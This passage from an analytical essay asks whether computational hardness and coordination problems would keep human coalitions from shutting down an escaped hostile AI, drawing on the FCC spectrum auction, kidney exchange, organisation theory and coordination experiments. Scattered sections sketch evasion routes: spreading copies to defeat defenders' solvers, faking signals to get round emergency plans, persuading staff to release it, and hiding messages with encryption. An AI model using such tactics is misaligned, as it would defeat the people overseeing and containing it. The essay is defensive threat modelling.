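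The sale also had an incentive problem. Suppose a wireless company would pay 100 for a channel that stations N and S both use, and each station values its own rights at 30. If both have to sell, N can hold out for 70, since that still leaves 30 for S. But if S holds out for 70 too, the total price is then 140, and the deal fails. Congress dealt with this in 2012 by guaranteeing each station a channel, but not necessarily its current one. If N and S asked for too much, the FCC could buy out a third station on another channel and move them there.

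The FCC offered each station a high price and gradually lowered it. A station could drop out at any time and keep broadcasting. Before lowering a station's price, the FCC's software had to check that, if the station dropped out, it would still fit alongside all the stations staying on air. A single auction could require tens of thousands of these checks, with about a minute for each.

*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes the program that did the checking. It ran eight algorithms at once, which an automated search had tuned on problems from simulated auctions. The designers could take advantage of knowing the stations and the interference rules in advance. Each new problem also added just one station to a set that the program had already fitted in.

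They tested it on 10,000 problems that remained after they set aside the easy ones, which made up more than 97 percent of the problems in the main television band:

| Method | Solved within one minute |
|---|---|
| Best existing solver of its kind | 79.96% |
| Twenty existing solvers running at once | 81.58% |
| Custom program | 96.03% |

Running twenty solvers instead of one helped very little, while fitting the method to the problem helped a lot. The 4 percent of problems left unsolved did little harm because of the auction's rules. If the program ran out of time, the FCC assumed the station would not fit and stopped lowering that station's price, so at worst the agency paid somewhat too much.

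The designers also avoided harder problems. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could never compute the best national outcome exactly, even with weeks on powerful computers. The auction only had to check whether stations fitted, which is much easier in practice. The FCC also simplified the definition of interference, counting it from one station at a time instead of adding up the effects of all stations, because calculating the total for a single assignment took days.

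Newman and colleagues simulated the auction with 218 stations around New York, a case where they could compute an exact optimum. The simulated auction lost on average 4.8 percent more broadcasting value than necessary. The real auction raised $19.8 billion and paid $10.05 billion to 175 broadcasters.

The simulations also support Gwern's point about small leads. Nationally, the custom program solved 99.9 percent of all problems, including the easy ones, and a simple method that never moved a station it had already placed solved 98 percent. But auctions that used the simple method cost about three and a half times as much, a difference of $5.1 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, by Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, describes a later study of more detailed simulations. That study found a smaller gap between the custom program and the best existing solver, but using the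 existing solver could still have raised the average cost by more than 20 percent.

Much of this evidence comes from people who advised the FCC or built the program, and the simulations depend on their models of what each station was worth. But the auction certainly took place and cleared 14 channels, and it is a clear case of a large group of separate owners acting on the solution to an NP-complete problem. The owners had a legislature that could redefine their rights and an agency that collected the data, and the designers had years to prepare. States facing a hostile AI might have none of these advantages.

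### Matching kidney donors

People who need a kidney often have a relative who is willing to give one but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. In a two-way swap, A's donor gives to B and B's donor gives to A. In a three-way cycle, A's donor gives to B, B's to C and C's to A.

Finding the largest possible set of transplants is easy if the programme allows only two-way swaps or allows cycles of any length. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm (2007), in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets*, proved that the problem is NP-hard if the programme limits cycles to three pairs, or to any larger fixed number.

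Kidney exchanges limit the length of cycles partly because nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ. A donor might back out once their relative has a kidney, so all the operations in a cycle have to happen at the same time. A three-way cycle takes between 9 and 18 doctors and nearly six operating rooms. If every donor were certain to follow through, the operations could happen one after another, and one reason for the limit would disappear. The computation is therefore harder because the donors decide separately, which supports the argument from hardness. However, exchanges also limit cycles because late medical tests often rule out a transplant, and a failure in a long cycle affects more people.

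Despite the hardness proof, Abraham and colleagues solved simulated markets of 10,000 pairs exactly on an ordinary PC with one gigabyte of memory. The standard software they used for comparison ran out of memory at around 900 pairs. Their program first solved the easy version of the problem, which has no limit on cycle length, to get a ceiling on the number of transplants. Short cycles could almost always reach this ceiling, and the program could stop once it found a solution that did, because that solution had to be optimal.

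In the simulated markets, limiting exchanges to two-way swaps also mattered less as the pool grew. With 100 patients, two-way swaps alone could help 40 on average, compared with 53 for cycles of any length. With 10,000 patients, the figures were 5,470 and 5,590. A larger pool has far more possible combinations, including far more good ones.

A US exchange, the Alliance for Paired Donation, adopted the program in December 2006 and ran it every two weeks. Everyone understood that a single national exchange would save more lives, and the computation for one was ready, but the country still had at least four separate exchanges for what Abraham and colleagues call political and interpersonal reasons.

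Kidney exchanges still use exact methods. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that most exact approaches express the problem as an integer program, a set of linear rules whose variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with general-purpose software. The UK's National Health Service does this for its national programme, according to *Kidney Exchange* (2025). Many countries solve several hard problems in a row. Spain's programme first maximises the number of transplants, then chooses the solution with that many transplants that has the most separate exchanges, and then applies two further criteria.

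The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than the practical results. For cycles of up to three pairs, the best fast approximation method that Barkel and colleagues list guarantees only about two thirds of the possible transplants. *Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints* (2016) proves that, for one version of the problem, no fast method can always reach 13/14 of the best value unless P equals NP. But the paper's fast methods came very close to the optimum on simulated data.

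### Hardness as protection

If problems that are hard in the worst case are often easy in practice, their hardness is a poor defence. Voting theorists learned this when they tried to use hardness to stop voters from misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates who could win, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that a rule might still be safe if it was too hard for voters to work out which lie would help them.

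Under one voting rule, each candidate gets points for beating others in head-to-head comparisons, and ties go to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the most points. Deciding whether one voter can make a chosen candidate win under this rule is NP-complete. But under many common rules, a simple method works. The voter puts the chosen candidate first, then fills each remaining place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the chosen one.

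Later work weakened the proposal further. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that no voting rule with certain natural properties is usually hard to manipulate. Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote, which is NP-hard to manipulate, on simulated and real elections. In almost every case, a computer could quickly find a manipulation or show that there was none.

Human coalitions should be careful about relying on computational hardness to stop an AI from finding groups that would gain by leaving, because the proofs that such groups are hard to find are also worst-case results.

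An adversary can also make the worst case more likely. Gwern gives the example of Quicksort, a popular method for sorting a list. It typically sorts a million items in roughly 20 million steps, but some lists of that length take on the order of a trillion. At a billion steps a second, a typical list takes about 0.02 seconds and a worst-case list about 17 minutes. Such lists rarely occur by chance, but an attacker who knows how a website sorts its data can send them deliberately and overload the site.

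A hostile AI might do something similar by spreading its copies so that the dependencies between sites are as hard as possible for the defenders' software to handle. If it had the same software, it could test many arrangements in advance and choose one on which the software fails. The success of the television auction is weak evidence here, because no station was trying to make the channel assignments hard to compute.

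The defenders could randomise their algorithm. If Quicksort picks its pivots at random, no list is reliably slow to sort, and an attacker who can't predict the pivots can't force the worst case. But this relies on a special feature of sorting, and randomising a solver for an NP-hard problem offers no such guarantee. Closing every site still works if the defenders can manage it.

Some problems appear hard on nearly every instance. A computer can multiply two secret 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a way to recover typical primes of that size from their product on existing machines. Modern cryptography depends on problems like this, which is why Adams takes it as his model for containing AI. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical limit on AI, but its author accepts in the comments that even a superintelligence may be unable to break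 some codes.

An attacker can often avoid solving a computationally hard problem. Gwern points to the US National Security Agency, which has obtained encrypted information by stealing keys, tampering with hardware and tapping cables. A system that relies on hard problems to contain an AI would have to leave no easier way out, such as persuading an employee to release it. An AI can also use cryptography to send its copies messages that defenders can't read.

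Proofs for kidney exchange and team planning show that approximation can fail too. These are also worst-case results, but they rule out a fast method that reliably finds solutions close to the best.

### What a million times more computing buys

The theorems apply to humans and machines alike, but this doesn't mean that the two will perform equally well. Suppose one side can do a million times as much computing as the other in the same time. The advantage depends on how quickly the work grows with n, the size of the problem:

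| Growth of the work | Size the faster side can handle |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times as large |
| n² | 1,000 times as large |
| n³ | 100 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | about 20 more members |
| 3ⁿ | about 12.6 more members |
| 2^(2ⁿ) | less than one more, starting from five |

The work needed to divide n agents into coalitions optimally by dynamic programming grows as 3ⁿ. With a million times as much computing power, a planner that could handle 30 agents could handle 42, because 3^12.6 ≈ 1,000,000. Even then, neither the planner nor its opponent could divide a hundred agents optimally this way.

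If the work grows as n², a million times more computing multiplies the size of the problem that can be solved by 1,000. A planner that could compare every pair among 200 networks before a deadline could then compare every pair among 200,000. A large lead in computing therefore helps much more with a problem that has a fast method than with one that takes exponential time. An NP-hard problem can fall into either group in practice, depending on whether its instances have a structure that somebody has learned to exploit.

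When both sides use heuristics, extra time can bring diminishing returns. On the harder television problems, the custom program solved 87.73 percent in under a second and 96.03 percent within a minute, so running it roughly sixty times as long added about 8 percentage points. Preparation helped more than extra running time. The designers used weeks of computing on a large cluster to build the program, which then ran on a standard eight-core workstation. A side that knows in advance what problems it will face can use computing power to develop better methods before the crisis starts.

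A human coalition can use computers too, so computational hardness alone doesn't show that the AI would have more computing power. If the AI did have more, the advantage would matter most when it could find a good plan before a deadline that the coalition would miss, and when a slightly better plan could change the outcome. It would matter much less if the best plan were obvious, or if both sides could only make similar rough guesses. For example, a hundred operators who know that they all have to shut down at noon gain little from a faster computer, because their remaining problem is getting everyone to do it.

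## How organisations work with limited time and attention

Hospitals, armies and companies get thousands of people to act together every day without working out an optimal joint plan. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon spent much of his career explaining how. People have bounded rationality, meaning they decide with limited time, attention and computing power. One way to cope is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) contrasts this with maximising, the usual assumption in economics.

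Suppose a government needs an emergency headquarters and has a list of 1,000 buildings. Officials can score a building from 0 to 100 only by inspecting it, and every score is equally likely. If they inspect all 1,000, the best will score about 99.9. If they take the first building that scores at least 90, they will on average get a score of about 95 after ten inspections instead of 1,000.

In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner (1996) distinguishes two limits on rational decisions. The first is that observing, remembering, computing and communicating all use resources. A planner could in principle take this into account, for example by testing artillery shells only until the results are clear. The second is that people do not know everything that follows from what they know, so a coalition with all the facts may still not know which shutdown plan is best.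 Radner knew of no generally accepted theory of how to be rational about this kind of uncertainty.

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon described how organisations rely on routines that a familiar signal sets off. A fire crew decides who will drive and practises it before any alarm rings, so when one does, there is little left to compute or discuss. If a hundred network operators had rehearsed a shutdown, they would mainly need a signal to start.

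### Dividing the work

A group of a thousand people contains 499,500 pairs, so it would need that many channels if everyone had to keep in touch with everyone else. A tree-shaped hierarchy needs only 999, one between each person and their boss, since the person at the top has no boss.

Simon argued in *The architecture of complexity* (1962) that complex systems tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact much more within themselves than with each other. An organisation can imitate this by dividing its work so that most interaction stays inside units. Suppose the thousand people form a hundred teams of ten. Everyone talks to their own team, and each team's leader also talks to all the other leaders. This requires 4,500 channels within teams and 4,950 between leaders, together about 2 percent of the original number.

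Dividing the work also makes planning easier. If each of the thousand people has to make one yes-or-no decision, they have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint plans to choose from. But if each person's decision affects only their own team of ten, each team can compare its own 1,024 options, and the hundred teams compare 102,400 in all.

A few connections between teams are manageable. If headquarters has to make one yes-or-no decision that affects every team, the teams can solve their problems twice, once for each answer. Each further decision of this kind doubles the work. A computer checking a billion options a second needs less than two minutes for 20 such decisions and about three and a half years for 40. This method can therefore fail on tightly coupled tasks, whether people or an AI use it.

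Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon was a little optimistic about real systems. Connections that cut across units are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the same difficulty. For example, one team might shut down a data centre without knowing that the other teams' phones depend on it.

### How fast a hierarchy can be

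Organisations spend a lot of effort handling information. Radner reports that more than a third of employees in US firms, or even half, process information or support those who do.

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors with limited capacity. He asked how quickly a given number of them can turn incoming information into a decision. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, set out the fastest arrangement step by step:

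1. Divide N items equally among P managers. Each manager takes N/P units of time to reduce their share to one result.
2. Half of the managers pass their results to the other half, who each take one unit of time to combine two results into one.
3. Repeat the second step until one manager has the final result.

P managers working in parallel can find the best of N options in N/P + log₂P units of time, where log₂P is the number of times one can halve P before reaching 1. Suppose four managers, A, B, C and D, want to find the best of eight shutdown plans, and it takes an hour to read a plan and compare it with the best so far. Each manager reads two plans and keeps the better one, which takes two hours. B then passes a plan to A while D passes one to C, and A and C each spend an hour comparing it with their own. C passes the better plan to A, who needs one more hour to make the final comparison.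 They finish in four hours instead of the eight that one manager would need.

With 1,024 plans, more managers help a great deal at first:

| Managers | Hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 513 |
| 32 | 37 |
| 512 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 11 |

Adding managers cannot bring the time below 11 hours, or 1 + log₂N hours for N plans, because each hour of combining can at most halve the number of plans left. Radner called this the iron law of delay. He noted that the general version, which covers all kinds of computation, is a folk theorem, meaning that experts accept it without a general proof.

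Doubling the number of plans adds only one hour if the organisation can also double its managers. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in many of the earlier results, so having many deciders adds little burden for tasks of this kind. But the method works only if managers can combine partial results in any grouping, as they can when adding numbers or picking the largest. It can't find the best set of data centres to close if the value of closing one depends on which others close.

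The same formula applies to copies of an AI, but their unit of time may be much shorter. If a person needs an hour for each plan and an AI copy needs a second, the same arrangement takes people 11 hours and AI copies 11 seconds.

Dividing the work can also improve the decision. Schulte and Grüner model managers who sometimes make mistakes. If each comparison has a 10 percent chance of rejecting the better plan, the arrangement with 512 managers finds the best of 1,024 plans about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), because the best plan has to win ten comparisons. A single manager who compares the plans one after another finds it less than 1 percent of the time, because the best plan typically has to win hundreds.

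### Deciding on old information

The facts may change while an organisation is working out what to do. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) compares two ways to divide a resource among n shops whose needs keep changing. A central office can do the whole calculation, which takes 4 + log₂n periods, or it can divide the resource among divisions, each of which then divides its share among its own shops.

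If the central office made the allocation for all 1,024 shops by itself, it would use information 14 periods old. With 32 divisions of 32 shops each, the final allocation within divisions uses information only 9 periods old. If nine tenths of a shop's need carries over from each period to the next, about 23 percent of it carries over 14 periods and 39 percent carries over 9. Using divisions takes 3,201 computing steps instead of 3,073, and the split between divisions is based on older information, from 18 periods ago.

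In Van Zandt's model, the best size for an organisation shrinks as conditions change faster. An AI that moved quickly between networks would therefore give defenders a reason to let small local units make many of the decisions. However, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) found in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* that delay does not always make a larger organisation less efficient, because its members can share information and costs, and its risks partly cancel out.

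### Specialists

Only some people in an organisation need to know how to solve its rarer problems. In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Suppose a thousand networks each report one fault a day. If frontline technicians can fix 900 of the faults, two specialists who can each deal with 50 a day can fix the rest.

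In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organisation of US lawyers to estimate that working in knowledge hierarchies raises the legal industry's output by at least 30 percent. The figure depends partly on the assumptions of the model they used to estimate what lawyers would produce without these hierarchies.

*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) studies the balance between the time people save by specialising and the time they spend absorbing what other specialists have learned. Suppose a generalist takes 6 minutes to read a report from a power company or a phone company, and a specialist takes 4 minutes to read one from their own industry. The generalist needs 240 minutes to read 20 reports of each kind. Two specialists need 80 minutes each, and one then spends 10 minutes absorbing the other's summary. They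 finish after 90 minutes, having done 170 minutes of work between them. If the summary took 90 minutes to absorb, their total work would be 250 minutes, more than the generalist's.

In Bolton and Dewatripont's model, efficient networks are centralised, and people delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded. An earlier version of the paper, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), treats designing an organisation as deciding who may communicate with whom, because restricting access to some people saves everybody's time.

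But those restrictions can be dangerous when two units unexpectedly need to work together. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Economists have used the case to illustrate what can happen when units develop specialised languages that others don't share.

### What gets lost between levels

Orders can also change as they pass down a hierarchy. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each level carries out only a fraction *a* of what the level above intended. After *L* steps, the fraction left is *a*ᴸ. If each boss has ten subordinates, an order takes six steps to reach a million workers. With *a* = 0.9, 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, of what the top manager intended gets done. Williamson called this control loss, and it can happen even if everyone is loyal.

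*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures from one person to the next. In one chain, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after 18 people had each copied the previous person's version. A 2014 review by Henry Roediger and colleagues found that in almost every experiment using Bartlett's method, errors became more likely as the chain grew longer.

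These experiments support the idea of control loss but don't establish that a is 0.9 in real organisations. The result is very sensitive to a, since six steps deliver 94 percent of what was intended if a is 0.99 but 26 percent if it is 0.8. Organisations can also reduce the number of steps by sending written orders to everybody at once, which takes one step, or by giving each boss more subordinates. With a hundred subordinates per boss, an order reaches a million workers in three steps, which deliver more than 53 percent if a is above 0.81.

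Several economists have disputed Williamson's conclusion that control loss limits the size of firms. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that monitoring can stop errors from accumulating. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. But a manager who inspects the results can repeat the original order, which doesn't require a better copy. Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that control loss doesn't have to limit size if employees can't tell when their bosses are monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite a later paper as a mathematical refutation of this argument.

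Data on real firms don't settle whether organisations have a maximum size. Canbäck, in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, reported in 2002 that no US business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels, but cautioned that common sense about such limits proves nothing. Walmart now employs about two million people. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn use a simulation to argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses simulations to compare remedies such as mentoring in hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels. Simulations can show the effects of an assumed rate of control loss, but they can't establish the actual rate.

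Even in Williamson's model, a larger hierarchy gets more done in total. With a span of ten and a = 0.9, a million workers do as much useful work as about 531,000 perfectly directed ones, and 100,000 do as much as about 59,000. A firm stops growing because it has to pay everyone in full, but people defending themselves against an AI might accept the waste. Cleaning 53 percent of infected networks would be progress, but shutting down 53 percent of them would fail if the AI can survive on any network that stays up.

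### The designer's problem

Jacob Marschak and Radner developed team theory to work out how an organisation should share information and decisions, and set it out in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. A team's members all want the same outcome, but each has different information and controls only some of the actions. An organiser decides what each member observes, who reports to whom, and what rule each member follows.

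Suppose two repair depots share one crane, and each depot's region has an independent 50 percent chance of a power cut on any day. A repair is worth 10, but if both crews go out, they get in each other's way and achieve only 4 in total. Each depot knows only about its own region. If each sends a crew whenever its region has a power cut, they achieve 10 half the time and 4 a quarter of the time, or 6 a day on average. If only one depot ever sends a crew, the average is 5. If the depots call each other first, they can send exactly one crew whenever there is any power cut, which raises the average to 7.5. The organiser should have them call each other if the time spent on calls is worth less than the 1.5 a day they gain.

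Arrow points out in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that teams need separate rules for each member only because sending information takes resources. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, describes the general problem as one of agents with partial information, partial control and the same goal. That description also fits a Dec-POMDP, which adds a world that changes over time in response to the team's actions. Team theory therefore links how organisations work to the hardness results for planning when agents have separate information.

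Good summaries can greatly reduce how much each manager has to know. Van Zandt describes a team model by John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom in which each manager can read only three numbers besides their own budget. If one number accurately summarises the needs of each shop or division, 50 managers can divide a resource perfectly among 101 shops. But if managers can see figures only for individual shops, and the hierarchy has to be balanced, a firm can't grow beyond a certain size and stay efficient.

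Somebody still has to design the team, and Radner wrote that even simple team problems quickly became too hard for the organiser to solve, so designing a real firm must be harder still. Organisations therefore still face computational hardness, but they can deal with much of it before a crisis. Their designers can also settle for a design that is good enough, copy structures that work elsewhere and spend years correcting mistakes. Some economists argue that competition gradually eliminates firms with bad methods.

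### When there is no routine

These advantages mostly disappear when the situation is new. A coalition facing its first hostile AI would have no tested routine for responding, and earlier competition would not have eliminated coalitions that were bad at the task.

Hierarchies that pass up only the hard problems can also become overloaded. In the earlier example, frontline technicians could fix 900 of a thousand faults, and two specialists dealt with the rest. If a new kind of attack meant the technicians could fix only 500, the coalition would need ten specialists. With only two, it would fall behind by 400 faults a day.

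Routines are also predictable. An AI that obtained a coalition's emergency plan could learn which signals trigger it, then send false signals or keep its own actions below the level that triggers a response. Making some of the plan's choices secretly at random can help, but people may find a changing plan harder to rehearse.

### When nobody is in charge

A hierarchy works only if people accept orders. Under Simon's definition of authority, an employee lets a boss choose what the employee will do, within an area of acceptance. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote his examples of typing letters and laying bricks. States accept very few orders from anyone, and competing companies don't take orders from each other.

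A hundred states could set up a secretariat and communicate through it, which would reduce 4,950 pairwise channels to 100. The secretariat could collect reports and propose a plan, but it couldn't make any state follow the plan. Radner notes that even in a firm with one owner, people who make decisions using their own information can use that power to serve themselves. Every state in a coalition has this power, and the coalition has no owner who could dismiss a member.

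Without a common superior, the members have to bargain. Radner describes two divisions of a firm negotiating over 50,000 parts, where only the seller knows what they cost to make and only the buyer knows what they are worth. Each writes down a price in secret. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. For example, if the parts are worth 0.8 to the buyer and cost the seller 0.4, the buyer might offer 0.6 and the seller might ask for 0.5, so they trade at 0.55.

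If the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. The best is as efficient as any bargaining rules allow, and the worst gives neither side any profit. Computing even one typically means solving a difficult pair of differential equations. But in experiments, people rarely used equilibrium strategies and still did about as well on average as they would have in the best equilibrium. This is good evidence that people can bargain well without computing an equilibrium, although two people trading in a laboratory have a much easier task than a hundred states negotiating a shutdown.

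States and companies can also do some of the bargaining in advance by agreeing to accept orders on more matters. For example, they could authorise one agency to order a shutdown as soon as two named laboratories confirm that an AI has escaped. They would not have to negotiate during the crisis, but each operator could still refuse to obey.

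## What experiments show as human groups grow

A shutdown that fails if a single network stays up is a simple plan, but each operator has to guess whether all the others will join. Economists study such guesses with the minimum-effort game, in which players choose an effort level without talking to one another and the lowest level chosen limits what everyone earns.

In one version, players pick a whole number from 1 to 7 and earn, in dollars:

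0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone picked) − 0.10 × (own number)

If everyone picks 7, each earns 0.90, and nobody could earn more by picking anything else. If everyone picks 1, each earns 0.30. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 0.30.

The best joint plan is obvious, and nobody gains by letting the others down. The only danger is that someone will pick a low number. Suppose the players consider only 7 and 1. Then 7 is the better choice if there is more than a 50 percent chance that all the others pick it. If each of the others is 95 percent likely to pick 7, that chance is 95 percent in a pair but only 49 percent in a group of 15. In a group of a hundred, each of the others would have to be about 99.3 percent likely to pick 7 for that chance to reach 50 percent.

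### Pairs succeed and large groups fail

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups play this kind of game repeatedly. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, somebody picked 1 in every round after the third. When the same two people kept playing together, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the fifth-round results of several such experiments:

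| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

This is strong evidence for the second premise of the argument from hardness, that coordinating gets harder as the number of deciders grows. But the difficulty was not computational, so a faster computer would not have helped these groups. Talking to each other might have helped, although Weber notes that large groups find the game difficult even when they can talk.

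Weber proposed that large firms manage to coordinate, even though groups of eight in a laboratory can't, because firms start small. He began with two players and added others, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everybody knew that they had. When these groups reached twelve members, the lowest choice was still 7 in three of them, had fallen to 1 in another three, and was 3, 4 and 5 in the rest. In three further groups, the newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1 in all three by the time they had eight members. It also eventually fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve.

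Growing slowly therefore helps but often fails. The statistical evidence that it beats starting large is weak because there were so few groups. In a separate experiment, Weber let a manager decide when to add people. All four managers grew their groups too fast at first, but two started again more slowly and ended with twelve-person groups at 6 and 7.

Groups can also recover after failing to coordinate. Brandts and Cooper (2006) found that raising the rewards for coordination helped groups escape a bad outcome, and that a small increase worked as well as a large one. Most of the improvement lasted after the rewards fell again. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let people leave and merge groups in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large groups that coordinated well formed in most of the experiment's communities.

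A coalition with a few days to act has no time to grow slowly from two members. It could instead build on an alliance that already has a record of acting together, but new members would need to know that record. Unlike Weber's players, states can also watch whether the others are shutting down and reconnect if too few do.

### Colouring a network

Other experiments gave people problems that are hard to compute. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006), 38 students sat at separate computers, each controlling one point in a network. Each student had to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had, and the group was given only the fewest colours that made this possible. In most games the students could see only their neighbours' colours. They couldn't talk, and they had five minutes.

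They solved 31 of 38 games, half of those within 44 seconds. The average times below count 300 seconds for each failure. The last column gives the number of colour changes that a simple program needed, which picked a point with a conflict at random and recoloured it:

| Network | Colours needed | Games solved | Average seconds | Program's colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
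| Ring with 5 shortcuts | 2 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 shortcuts | 2 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Hubs, fewer links | 3 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
| Hubs, more links | 4 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

Finding a two-colouring is easy for a computer that sees the whole network, since it can colour one point and alternate from there. With three or more colours, the problem is NP-complete in general. The students had the most trouble with the networks that needed three or four colours. But their average times also varied from 41 to 144 seconds among the two-colourable networks, and the rings that people solved fastest were the slowest for the program. A laptop could colour any of these networks almost instantly, so the students' difficulty came mainly from working separately.

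When every student could see the whole network, the group solved the ring networks faster but failed all four games on networks with hubs. The students may have had too much to look at, or neglected their own part of the problem. In *From “In” to “Over”*, by contrast, individuals who could see a whole network and worked alone did well on three types of problem. That fits the idea that these problems are easier for a single planner, but it isn't a direct comparison of one person with a group on the same networks.

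Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, gave 36 people two tasks, colouring and consensus, on the same 18 networks. In consensus, everyone has to choose the same colour, which a computer controlling all the points could achieve by picking any colour. The players solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games.

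The networks started as six tight clusters of six people, and the experimenters replaced some links inside clusters with random ones. More random links made consensus easier and colouring harder. In the most clustered networks, each cluster usually agreed on a colour quickly, then spent most of the game in a standoff with clusters that had chosen another. Blocs of allied states could get stuck in a similar standoff over rival plans, even though choosing a plan is computationally trivial.

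### Agreeing despite different preferences

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009), 36 people had one minute to agree on red or blue. Some earned more if the group chose red and others if it chose blue, but nobody earned anything without unanimity. They succeeded in 55 of 81 games.

In 27 of those games, the minority who preferred one colour had 6, 9 or 14 members and held the best-connected positions. The group reached agreement in 24 of them, always on the minority's colour. Groups reached agreement in 14 of 27 games when both sides had strong preferences, compared with 22 of 27 when only one side did. They did better when most people's links were to the other side. A few well-connected states might therefore speed up agreement on a shutdown, but the other states might dislike the terms.

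Across about six years of such experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, participants earned 88 percent of the most they could have. Players in a later series did much worse, succeeding in only 41 percent of games. They started with few or no links and had to buy them out of their earnings while trying to agree on a colour. Each player would have preferred that others pay for the links. An improvised coalition would also have to set up its own communication channels while it negotiates.

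Almost all these groups had 36 or 38 members, so the experiments show how network shape affects groups of that size but provide little evidence about the effects of growth. Network shape also doesn't matter in every task. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had 24 people decide how much to give to a shared fund and found that network shape had no significant effect on how much they gave. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) found that people in clustered networks were no more likely than people in random ones to settle on an outcome that was better for everyone but risky.

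### Opponents inside the group

*Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (Hajaj, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to a human coalition with an enemy inside it. Twenty players had one minute to agree on a colour and earned a bonus if they did, while zero, two or five hidden opponents earned a bonus only if they failed. In all, 556 people played 1,080 games.

Without opponents, the players agreed 58 percent of the time. Opponents reduced agreement through their positions in the network as well as their actions. With five opponents, removing them would have disconnected 34 percent of the networks, and in networks like these the players agreed only about 15 percent of the time. This is roughly the 17 percent expected by chance if a network were split into two separate halves, since both halves would reach agreement with probability 0.58², or about 34 percent, and would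 pick the same colour half of that time.

Letting neighbours exchange messages helped more when there were more opponents. It raised the success rate by 23.5 percent with no opponents, 35.1 percent with two and 54.5 percent with five. Marking a few players as trustworthy helped only when there were five opponents and neighbours could exchange messages. The opponents sent misleading messages, but rarely blatant ones, perhaps to avoid giving themselves away.

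An earlier experiment, *Does communication help people coordinate?*, found that messages between neighbours made no difference, but messages everybody could see helped considerably. Hajaj and colleagues think their own results differed because players in the earlier experiment could also see a bar showing how close the whole group was to agreement, which they removed from theirs. Players who could see the bar had less to learn from their neighbours. Twenty operators who could all see which networks were down might similarly need few messages.

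### A few random bots

A group can get stuck when nobody can improve matters by changing only their own choice. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether a little randomness would help. They ran 230 colouring games with 4,000 people in networks of 20 points and three colours. In most of the games, three simple bots replaced three people. The bots normally chose the colour with the fewest conflicts, but some chose at random 10 or 30 percent of the time.

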